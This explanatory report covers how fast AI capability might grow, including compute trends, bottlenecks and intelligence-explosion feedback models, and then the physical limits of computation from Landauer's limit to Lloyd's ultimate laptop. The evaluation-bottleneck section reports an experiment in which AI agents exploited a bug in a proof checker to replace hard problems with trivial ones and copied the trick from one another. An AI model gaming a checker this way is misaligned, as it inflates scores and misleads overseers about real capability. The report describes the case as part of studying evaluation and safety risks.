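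### Will exponential compute bring exponential capability?

Genewein and colleagues consider how AI might develop from human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems more capable than large organizations of people. They estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips deliver 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, investment in chips grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying the three factors gives 11.25, which they round down.

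If effective compute grows tenfold each year and every tenfold increase adds the same amount of capability, capability rises in a straight line over time. If capability is instead proportional to effective compute, it also grows tenfold each year. Genewein and colleagues say that either outcome is possible, as is anything in between. Straight-line progress could still be fast, but it depends on exponential growth in compute. If we added only today's amount of effective compute each year, after ten years we would have 11 times as much. That is about one tenfold increase instead of ten, so capability would rise only about a tenth as much.

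More compute can also run more copies of the same system. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They argue that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, could amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were smarter than a human. The copies would have to divide the work well, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together.

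The report lists seven possible bottlenecks and what might relieve each one.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good training data run short | Simulations, practice and text that AI systems generate |
| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency and new infrastructure |
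| Limits of neural networks | The present approach can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | Nobody can measure general ability beyond the human level | Automated tests and AI assistance for human judges |
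| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition |

High-quality training text will run out later this decade, according to an estimate in the report. More compute can help by letting a model generate many answers, the best of which can be kept as training data. Training a model on its own unfiltered output makes it worse, so this works only if there is a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones.

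That makes evaluation more of a bottleneck. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and organized a boycott, but they had no way to stop it. With more compute, such a group would find more ways to exploit a faulty test, and its scores could rise without its mathematics improving.

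The abstraction bottleneck is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. Nobody has run this experiment at the scale of a modern model. If they are right, a system would have to develop new concepts by observing and testing the physical world, and more chips don't speed up chemical reactions or biological growth.

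### Returns to reinvested intelligence

An AI system that can do research may help build its successor, so some of the gains from compute go back into making compute more useful. I. J. Good, the statistician behind the theorem on free information, wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion", the kind of hard takeoff that Naam later disputed. In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recast this as a question of how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in better hardware or algorithms.

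Yudkowsky has compared such growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing only if each split atom causes more than one other to split on average. If each improvement leads to another nine-tenths as large, the improvements shrink toward zero and add up to ten times the first. If each is instead a tenth larger than the one before, the total grows without limit.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on rapid growth continuing for a very long time. He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures, and that the parts of a process that nobody can speed up hold back the rest. He also cited the slow gains that Thompson and colleagues had found in chess and other fields.

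Chips show how strong the first of these effects can be. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the growth in chip performance now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They reply that artificial researchers would be much easier to multiply than human ones. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after a little more than a year. This answers Thorstad's objection about the supply of thinking, but not about experiments, which still need time and equipment.

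The loop sustains itself only if the feedback is strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this comparison as a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Improvements amplify one another when the number exceeds one. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers can speed up progress without changing that number, so fast progress alone is not evidence of an intelligence explosion.

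Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the loop from three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They set the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points on Epoch's index. With these values, the loop sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual increase has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

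At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then about 0.3%, with the gains shrinking toward zero and adding up to roughly 2.4%. In this model, AI already speeds up its own development, but continued growth still depends on more researchers and more compute from outside.

The result is sensitive to uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already sustain itself. A faster increase in research effort would raise the threshold again. The 9% figure rests partly on what engineers say about their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues find signs that the effect is getting stronger. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization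 that measures AI capabilities, two of the researchers wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that passes the threshold may stall. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes only one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a growth spurt. They add that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy, because algorithms are easier to test than much other work.

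In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a more dramatic result by including other parts of the economy. Better AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result describes growth that would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it. Cunningham and colleagues leave this economic loop out of their main estimate, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

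Limited compute could stop the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. If artificial researchers think of useful experiments faster than the available chips can run them, better researchers make each additional chip more valuable. A self-improving system would then have more reason to seek compute as it became more capable.

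## A chip at the lowest possible energy per operation

A chip turns the electricity it uses into heat, and the price of computing depends partly on how many operations the chip can do per joule, the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. Physics limits that number for computers that erase information, as almost all do. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit (a 0 or a 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero.

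### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A box that contains a single gas particle and has a thin wall across the middle can store one bit. The bit is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means resetting it to 0 using the same steps whatever its value was before. A device that first checked where the particle was would need to store the result, which would be another bit to erase.

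We can erase the bit in three steps:

1. Pull out the wall, so that the particle can move through the whole box.
2. Slowly push a piston in from the right until the particle has only the left half.
3. Put the wall back and withdraw the piston. The box now stores a 0.

Only the second step takes work, because the particle keeps hitting the piston. On average, a single particle with a volume V to move in exerts a pressure of kT/V. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V₀ to V₀/2 gives

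W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln V₀ − kT ln(V₀/2) = kT ln 2.

The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which the surroundings keep constant. That energy is the same at the end as at the start, so all the work has gone into the surroundings as heat.

Erasing a bit takes at least this much energy in other kinds of memory too. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) summarizes the physicist Leo Szilard's description of an engine that runs the process in reverse. If we know which half holds the particle, we can put a piston in the empty half and let the particle push it out, which turns kT ln 2 of heat from the surroundings into work. To repeat the cycle, we must erase our record of where the particle was. If erasing it took less than kT ln 2 of work, the engine could turn heat into work indefinitely with no other effect, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

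At 300 K, about 27 °C, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) use this figure as a benchmark for AI systems.

Cooling a computer doesn't lower the minimum total energy per operation, because a refrigerator has to pump out the heat. Even with an ideal refrigerator, the total is still at least kT ln 2 at the temperature of the surroundings. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that needs an estimated five times the minimum energy. The bit works at −269 °C, where an ideal refrigerator in a warm room would use about 70 joules to remove each joule of heat. Cooling therefore takes away much of the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Only colder surroundings, such as those of a much older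 universe, would lower the limit.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

Some philosophers of physics consider the standard arguments for Landauer's limit circular, because they assume the second law of thermodynamics and physicists also use the limit to defend that law. This made experiments important, but nobody managed to test the limit directly for fifty years. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes an early direct test that used a tiny particle in a trap with two wells as the memory. As the researchers erased the memory more slowly, the average heat released leveled off at the predicted minimum.

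That trap did not always erase the bit completely, so the result needed a correction. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer avoided the problem by using a computer to control the forces. Their memory was a fluorescent particle, 200 nanometers wide, in water. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located the particle and the computer adjusted the voltages that pushed it. These adjustments made the particle move as if it were in a landscape with two valleys, five micrometers apart, and a hill between them.

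To erase the bit, the computer lowered the hill, tilted the landscape to the right, raised the hill again and removed the tilt. The particle always ended up in the right-hand valley. In a control experiment, the computer lowered and raised the hill without tilting the landscape, so the particle could end up on either side. The bit had two possible states both before and after, so there was no net erasure.

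The team calculated the work from the particle's path and the changing energy landscape, then estimated what it would be for an infinitely slow cycle. Erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a prediction of kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. The control took 0.05 kT, close to the predicted zero. Some individual erasures took less work than the limit because random motion helped, but the average was not below it.

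Faster erasures needed more energy. According to the team's fitted curve, a 15-second erasure needed about 2.1 kT, three times the limit. These figures exclude the energy used by the equipment. In 15 seconds, the five-milliwatt laser that lit the particle emitted more than 10¹⁸ times as much energy as the erasure needed.

A memory that stores a bit by holding a particle in one of two wells can take less energy to erase if the wells differ in size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes an experiment in which erasing such a memory took less than kT ln 2. But a full cycle of writing and erasing saves no energy, because moving the particle into the smaller well to write a bit takes extra work.

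### From erasures to arithmetic

The minimum energy per operation depends on how many bits the operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, considers operations that take in two 8-bit numbers and output one, erasing 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps and calculates a ceiling of about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. It estimates that today's chips achieve around 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement.

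We can check today's figure against a chip's specifications. Nvidia's H100, a leading data-center chip in 2023, performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² per joule. The energy for one such operation could in principle erase about 250 million bits. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that the ideal energy per operation is proportional to the square of the number of bits. On that assumption, the H100 could do at most 5.7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, so a chip from 2026 should come close to 10¹³ per joule.

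The count of 10 erasures is much more optimistic because it assumes that the circuit erases almost nothing except the surplus input bits. Ho and colleagues describe a conventional 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates with one output bit each and 56 adders with two. If every calculation overwrites all of these bits, it erases up to 176, which lowers the ceiling to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013) made a similar gate-by-gate count in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier* and found considerable potential for savings. Both ceilings leave out memory and data movement.

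### Why present transistors will stall earlier

Almost all processors use CMOS transistor circuits, which will probably stop improving long before they reach these ceilings. One reason is that heat can flip a switch at random, so each switch needs an energy barrier to prevent this. The chance that heat pushes a switch over a barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per opportunity. With a barrier at the Landauer limit, kT ln 2, the chance is one half. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles per second. If every transistor has one opportunity to fail per cycle, keeping errors to about one a second across the chip requires a barrier of 46 kT, or 67 times the Landauer limit. Conventional transistors turn most of that energy into heat whenever they switch.

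Wires probably use even more energy than transistors. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it takes per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues found that capacitance per centimeter barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut the charging energy by a factor of 12. According to research they cite, lowering it below about 0.2 volts would lose more energy to leaking current than it saved.

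Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency of the best possible chip by giving each uncertain quantity a plausible range and drawing random values from those ranges. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, which they convert to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The 16-bit figure is 207 times the H100's efficiency, but it is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, so the true multiple could easily be 40 or 1,000. The paper also omits the factor of ln 2 from the Landauer limit, giving it as kT, or 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but this error is small compared with the other uncertainties.

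The next table converts these estimates to 8-bit operations, using the same square rule.

| Case | Operations per joule | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 5.7 × 10¹² | 1 |
| Best conventional transistors | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 200 times |
| Landauer limit, 176 erasures per operation | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 350,000 times |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 million times |

If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, chips would improve by the factor of 200 in about 21 years and reach the limit in the mid-2040s. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's latest manufacturing process makes chips up to 70% more energy-efficient than those made with the process it introduced in 2021. Chips would need ten improvements of that size to reach the limit.

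Electricity is currently a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 costing $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. But even if chips became almost free, the price of compute could not stay below the cost of the electricity it uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 6 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train the language model Chinchilla would cost about $12,000 in electricity on H100s running at their rated efficiency. At the estimated efficiency limit for conventional transistors, the electricity would cost about $57.

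### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. When an ordinary computer replaces 2 and 2 with their sum, 4, it loses information, because 1 and 3 also add up to 4. If it keeps one of the original numbers along with the sum, it can recover the other by subtraction. Landauer considered a computer that kept a record of every step, but the records would soon fill its memory.

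His colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs the calculation forward while keeping its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backward. The table shows how this works for (3 + 5) × 7. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 stay in memory throughout.

| Step | Workspace A | Workspace B | Answer |
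|---|---|---|---|
| Start with blank memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 3 + 5 to A | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Add A × 7 to B | 8 | 56 | 0 |
| Copy B into the answer | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| Subtract A × 7 from B | 8 | 0 | 56 |
| Subtract 3 + 5 from A | 0 | 0 | 56 |

The workspace is blank again, but the computer has erased nothing, because at every step the current contents of its memory determined the previous ones. Copying the answer takes almost no energy in principle, but it uses up blank memory, and Takahashi and Hayashi point out that blank memory is itself a resource. Someone had to prepare it, and reusing it later means erasing the answer. A calculation with a trillion steps and a 64-bit answer would still need only 64 erasures.

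Running everything backward roughly doubles the number of steps, and a long calculation needs a great deal of memory for its intermediate results. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use less memory by taking more time. Suppose we divide a calculation into eight stages. The simple method saves the result of every stage, so it stores eight results at once and runs a stage 15 times, eight forward and seven backward. The computer can instead clear some results early and recalculate them when it needs them to clear later ones. It then stores at most four results at once but runs a stage 27 times. With 1,024 stages, the number of stored results falls from 1,024 to 11, while the number of runs rises from 2,047 to 59,049.

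Errors set another limit. To correct one, the computer has to find out what went wrong, and it must eventually erase that information. If each operation fails with probability p, a record of which operations failed takes at least

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per operation on average. One failure per million operations means about 0.00002 erasures per operation, or nearly 500,000 times fewer than the 10 in Forethought's estimate. A reversible computer could therefore go far beyond the ceiling for ordinary computers, but not infinitely far.

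### Why reversible circuits run slowly

Avoiding erasure could already save energy, even though present chips are far above the Landauer limit, as Thornton (2026) explains in *RENESIS*. An ordinary circuit suddenly connects a wire to the power supply or to ground, and the energy turns into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually, so most of the energy can flow back into the supply. But the circuit can recover the energy only if it has information about whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If it has erased that information, it loses the wire's full electrical energy, about a million times the Landauer limit.

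Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V in an ordinary circuit wastes ½CV², however slowly the circuit runs. For an adiabatic circuit, Thornton gives the loss as

E = (RC/T) CV²,

where R is the resistance and T is now the time over which the voltage rises. If T is 100 times RC, the circuit loses a fiftieth as much as an ordinary one. Taking ten times longer reduces the loss by another factor of ten, but current leaks the whole time. Past a certain point, the extra leakage outweighs the saving. Most adiabatic circuits also use two wires for every signal, which roughly doubles the number of devices, and the supply that produces the gradual voltage changes loses energy too.

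More chips can make up for the lower speed. A chip running at half speed does half as many operations per second and loses half as much energy on each, so it needs a quarter of the power. Two of them match the original's speed with half the power. At the 2023 prices above, though, the second chip would cost $30,000 and save $1,500 of electricity. Reversible computing becomes attractive if chips get much cheaper or if the supply of electricity limits how many can run.

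### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire Computing, a London company, is making the best-known attempt to build such a chip commercially. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire claimed its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the claim. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes a test in August 2025 in which Vaire's chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Michael Frank, a Vaire scientist, said Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

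According to Quantum Zeitgeist's secondhand account, *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, the chip ran at 500 MHz. It reports that a conventional driver would have lost 1.41 times as much energy on Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much on a simple array of capacitors. These ratios imply energy savings of 29% for the adder, which agrees with Science News, and 44% for the array. Vaire's simulations had predicted a factor of two. Co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the power supply and kept the logic simple. Vaire plans to focus on the logic in a second chip and aim for competitive power use, speed and size.

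Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expected the technology to take a long time to spread because it is slow and making up for that adds to the cost. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) described Vaire's device as a promising component, with more demonstrators still needed.

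Engineers also lack design software. Thornton found that they still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand, and in August 2026 published RENESIS to convert ordinary circuit designs into reversible ones automatically. Thornton does not expect such circuits to replace general-purpose processors. The circuits suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, such as the arithmetic in an AI chip, while conventional circuits handle control.

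## A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

The Landauer limit sets the minimum heat a computer releases when it erases information, but it doesn't limit how fast the computer can run. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the greatest speed and memory that physics might allow a one-kilogram, one-liter computer. He called this computer the "ultimate laptop" and warned that engineers might never reach its limits, however ingenious they became.

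### How energy limits speed

A bit flips when the system that stores it changes to a state that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this change takes at least a time

t = πħ/2E,

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Physicists call this the Margolus-Levitin theorem.

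The proof is short. A quantum state can combine parts with different energies. Suppose that a measurement of the energy would give Eₙ with probability pₙ. Each part behaves like a clock hand that turns through an angle Eₙt/ħ in a time t. The system has reached a fully distinguishable state only when the hands, weighted by their probabilities, cancel out:

Σ pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) = 0 and Σ pₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) = 0.

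For any angle x of zero or more, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). If we put in x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply by pₙ and add up all the parts, the cosines and sines vanish and only the average energy E remains:

0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ).

Rearranging gives t ≥ πħ/2E. A state that is half at zero energy and half at 2E changes as fast as the theorem allows, because the phase of the zero-energy part stays fixed while the phase of the other part makes half a turn in this minimum time.

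One joule is therefore enough for 6 × 10³³ flips per second. Margolus and Levitin also showed that a system that runs through a long series of different states, instead of switching between two, can change state only half as fast.

A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules. If a one-kilogram computer used all of it to flip bits, it could perform 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, or half as many if it had to pass through a long series of different states. Adding processors would not raise the total, because a thousand logic gates that share the energy equally each run a thousand times slower than a single gate with all of it.

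### Memory and temperature

A memory of m bits needs 2^m different states, so a system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. The system's entropy is S = k ln W, so it can store S/(k ln 2) bits.

To use all its energy for computing, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation. Lloyd estimated its entropy by treating the liter as a box full of light. Light with a temperature T in a volume V has

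E = π²V(kT)⁴ / (15ħ³c³) and S = 4E/3T.

With 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules in one liter, the first equation gives a temperature of 590 million kelvin, nearly 40 times that of the Sun's center. The second gives an entropy of 2.0 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, or 2.1 × 10³¹ bits of memory. Including other kinds of particles would increase the memory only slightly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would increase it just tenfold.

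The high temperature comes from packing so much energy into a liter, not from waste heat. The machine's exact state would be fully determined while it followed its program, but to an outsider it would look like a small piece of the Big Bang.

The laptop's memory could limit it long before its speed does. In a fifth of a second, it could perform one operation for each of the up to 10⁵⁰ positions in chess, but it could store the results for only a tiny fraction of them.

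### Heat and errors

A reversible computer needs to release heat only when it corrects errors or resets its memory. Lloyd estimated how fast the laptop could radiate away information about its errors. At 590 million kelvin, a one-liter cube radiates 4.0 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, which is enough to carry away 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. At full speed, the laptop could therefore correct only about one error per 7.5 billion operations. It would also have to take in energy as fast as it radiated it, replacing its entire mc² every fifth of a nanosecond.

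This estimate allows one bit per error. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) allow more bits per error, to include identifying which operation failed. By that count, the laptop could tolerate only about three errors per trillion operations.

One error per million operations would slow the laptop to 3 × 10⁴⁵ operations per second, 160,000 times below the ceiling. At 1,000 K, a temperature that solid materials can survive, the laptop would radiate only 3.4 kilowatts, which would let it erase 3.6 × 10²³ bits per second. With the same error rate, it could perform 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations per second. The ceiling is more than 10²² times higher than that, though pumping a coolant through the laptop would help.

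Lloyd also considered a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations per second. To reach that speed while radiating its heat at 1,000 K, the machine could make no more than about one error per 10¹⁸ operations. Reading the whole memory through a single channel at a trillion bits per second would take about 300,000 years.

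### Density and communication

Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimeter laptop. The laptop performs 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, so each bit can flip 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second, or about 8 billion times while light crosses the machine. If every step needed a result from the other side, most of the laptop's capacity would go unused. It is therefore better suited to parallel work, in which many parts of a calculation proceed independently, than to serial work, in which each step needs the result of the one before.

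A smaller machine has shorter delays but less memory. If we made the laptop 10,000 times narrower with the same energy, and the formulas for light still held, the temperature would rise by a factor of 1,000 and the memory would shrink by the same factor. Each remaining bit would flip 1,000 times as often. Because signals would cross the machine 10,000 times faster, each bit would flip about 800 million times per crossing, a tenth as many as before.

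The kilogram can be compressed only until it becomes a black hole, with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ meters, about two trillionths of the radius of a proton. The table compares the two extremes, using Lloyd's figures and ratios calculated from them.

| | One-liter laptop | Black hole |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Flips per bit per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10³⁴ |
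| Time for a signal to reach the other side | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds |
| Flips per bit in that time | 8 billion | 0.2 |

A signal can travel around the black hole to the far side before a typical bit flips once, so the computation is fully serial. The memory is just under five petabytes, which present storage systems can hold.

The black hole also reaches a more general limit, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains an energy E can hold at most

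I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits. Without such a limit, dropping an object into a black hole might reduce the total entropy, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. For a kilogram in a sphere ten centimeters across, the Bekenstein bound is 1.3 × 10⁴² bits, 60 billion times the laptop's memory. At the radius of the black hole, it falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly what the hole can store. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* applies the bound to a single carbon atom and gets about 10⁸ bits.

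Nobody knows whether a black hole could run a program. In principle, a programmer would choose the state of the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation it emits as it evaporates. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for about 10³² operations. Reilly and Lloyd think such a machine is probably impractical. A black hole has too little memory to absorb the errors from so many operations unless it makes fewer than roughly one error per 10¹⁵ operations. Decoding the radiation might also be as hard as breaking a strong cipher.

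Gravity also limits larger machines. In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu combined the Margolus-Levitin theorem with the condition for collapse into a black hole. The mass that a region can hold without collapsing grows in proportion to its width, not its volume, so doubling a computer's width at most doubles its maximum speed, even though its volume grows eightfold. A sphere ten centimeters across can hold between five and six times the mass of the Earth before it collapses, so a one-kilogram laptop of that size is far below this limit.

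### Bremermann's limit

Four decades before Lloyd, the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no computer or living thing can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. He assumed that a machine represents each bit by a small amount of energy ΔE. He took the uncertainty principle to mean that measuring this energy within a time Δt requires ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is 2πħ. A machine of mass m has an energy of mc², so it can process at most mc²/h bits per second. This is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ for one kilogram, or 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ per gram, which he rounded up.

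Lloyd's ceiling is exactly four times Bremermann's limit of mc²/h, though Bremermann counted bits sent through the machine's channels and Lloyd counted flips. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle, which does not set a minimum time for measuring energy. The Margolus-Levitin theorem avoids this problem.

Bremermann used his limit to argue that faster machines alone would not solve problems that require enormous searches. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about 10⁹³ bits, whereas chess has around 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves. His colleague W. W. Bledsoe combined the limit with the speed of light and found that no computer made of ordinary matter could retrieve data from memory in less than about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A larger machine takes longer to send signals, and a smaller one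 has too little mass to process the data any faster.

### Jordan's objection

Lloyd's ceiling assumes that each operation moves the computer into a state distinguishable from the previous one. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, defended this assumption by pointing out that only such states can be told apart without ambiguity. But a computer only needs to produce a readable answer at the end. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, described a quantum computer that performs any number of operations while passing through only a few distinguishable states.

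Jordan's computer has an internal clock with one position for each step of the program. The clock is in a quantum superposition, a combination of many positions, and the data at each position are in the state the program should have reached by that step. For a program of G steps, the superposition is about G positions wide. When the superposition moves forward by one position, the new state overlaps almost completely with the old one. The state becomes distinguishable from the original only after the superposition has moved by about its own width, and by then the computer has performed about G operations. Idle steps at both ends ensure the clock starts before the first real operation and finishes after the last.

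The whole program takes roughly as long as the theorem requires for one flip. The timing of each operation is highly uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the operations stay in the right order. The theorem still holds, but it no longer limits the number of operations.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) gives a simpler example that uses one qubit, a quantum bit. A computer receives a long string of 0s and 1s and must name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count of 1s is divided by 2n. Each 1 in the string turns the qubit by 1/n of a full flip to the opposite state. At the end, a remainder of 0 leaves the qubit where it started and a remainder of n leaves it in the opposite state, so a single measurement can rule out one of them. If n is 100, each turn takes a hundredth of the time of a full flip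 with the same energy. But small errors in the angle add up, so a longer string requires more precise turns.

In Jordan's design, if the forces between the qubits have a fixed strength, a longer program lowers the energy the computer needs but doesn't make it faster. Raising the speed at a fixed energy requires ever stronger forces, so Jordan did not conclude that computers could be infinitely fast. It is an open question whether another design could avoid this. Jordan also left open whether such a computer could work despite noise, and Sinitsyn raised the same doubt.

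Jordan suggested that limits on bit density and signal speed might restore a ceiling. An operation on two neighboring bits takes at least as long as light needs to travel between them. In Lloyd's laptop, the average spacing is 3.6 trillionths of a meter, which light crosses in 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds. This would allow roughly 2 × 10⁵¹ operations per second, about three times Lloyd's ceiling. If Lloyd's estimate of the memory is right, the speed of light therefore gives a similar limit without the disputed assumption, at least for operations that combine bits.

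Reilly and Lloyd restated the energy limit in 2025 without discussing Jordan's construction. They argued that flipping a bit within a given time takes a certain amount of energy, and derived the maximum number of operations from that. Jordan accepts the energy requirement but disputes that it sets a maximum number of operations. Reilly and Lloyd's analysis of error correction is relevant to the question of noise, but it does not show that Jordan's design would fail. The figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is therefore a limit on complete flips, and nobody has proved that every computation needs one flip per operation.

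### The distance from a present chip

Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per logical operation. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts, so it can perform at most 7 × 10¹⁸ logical operations per second, or about 7,000 for each 16-bit FLOP. The next table uses an assumed weight of one kilogram for the chip with its board and heat sink. Counting only the few grams of silicon would make the chip's speed per kilogram several hundred times higher, which hardly matters on this scale.

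| One-kilogram computer | Logical operations per second | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 with board and heat sink | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
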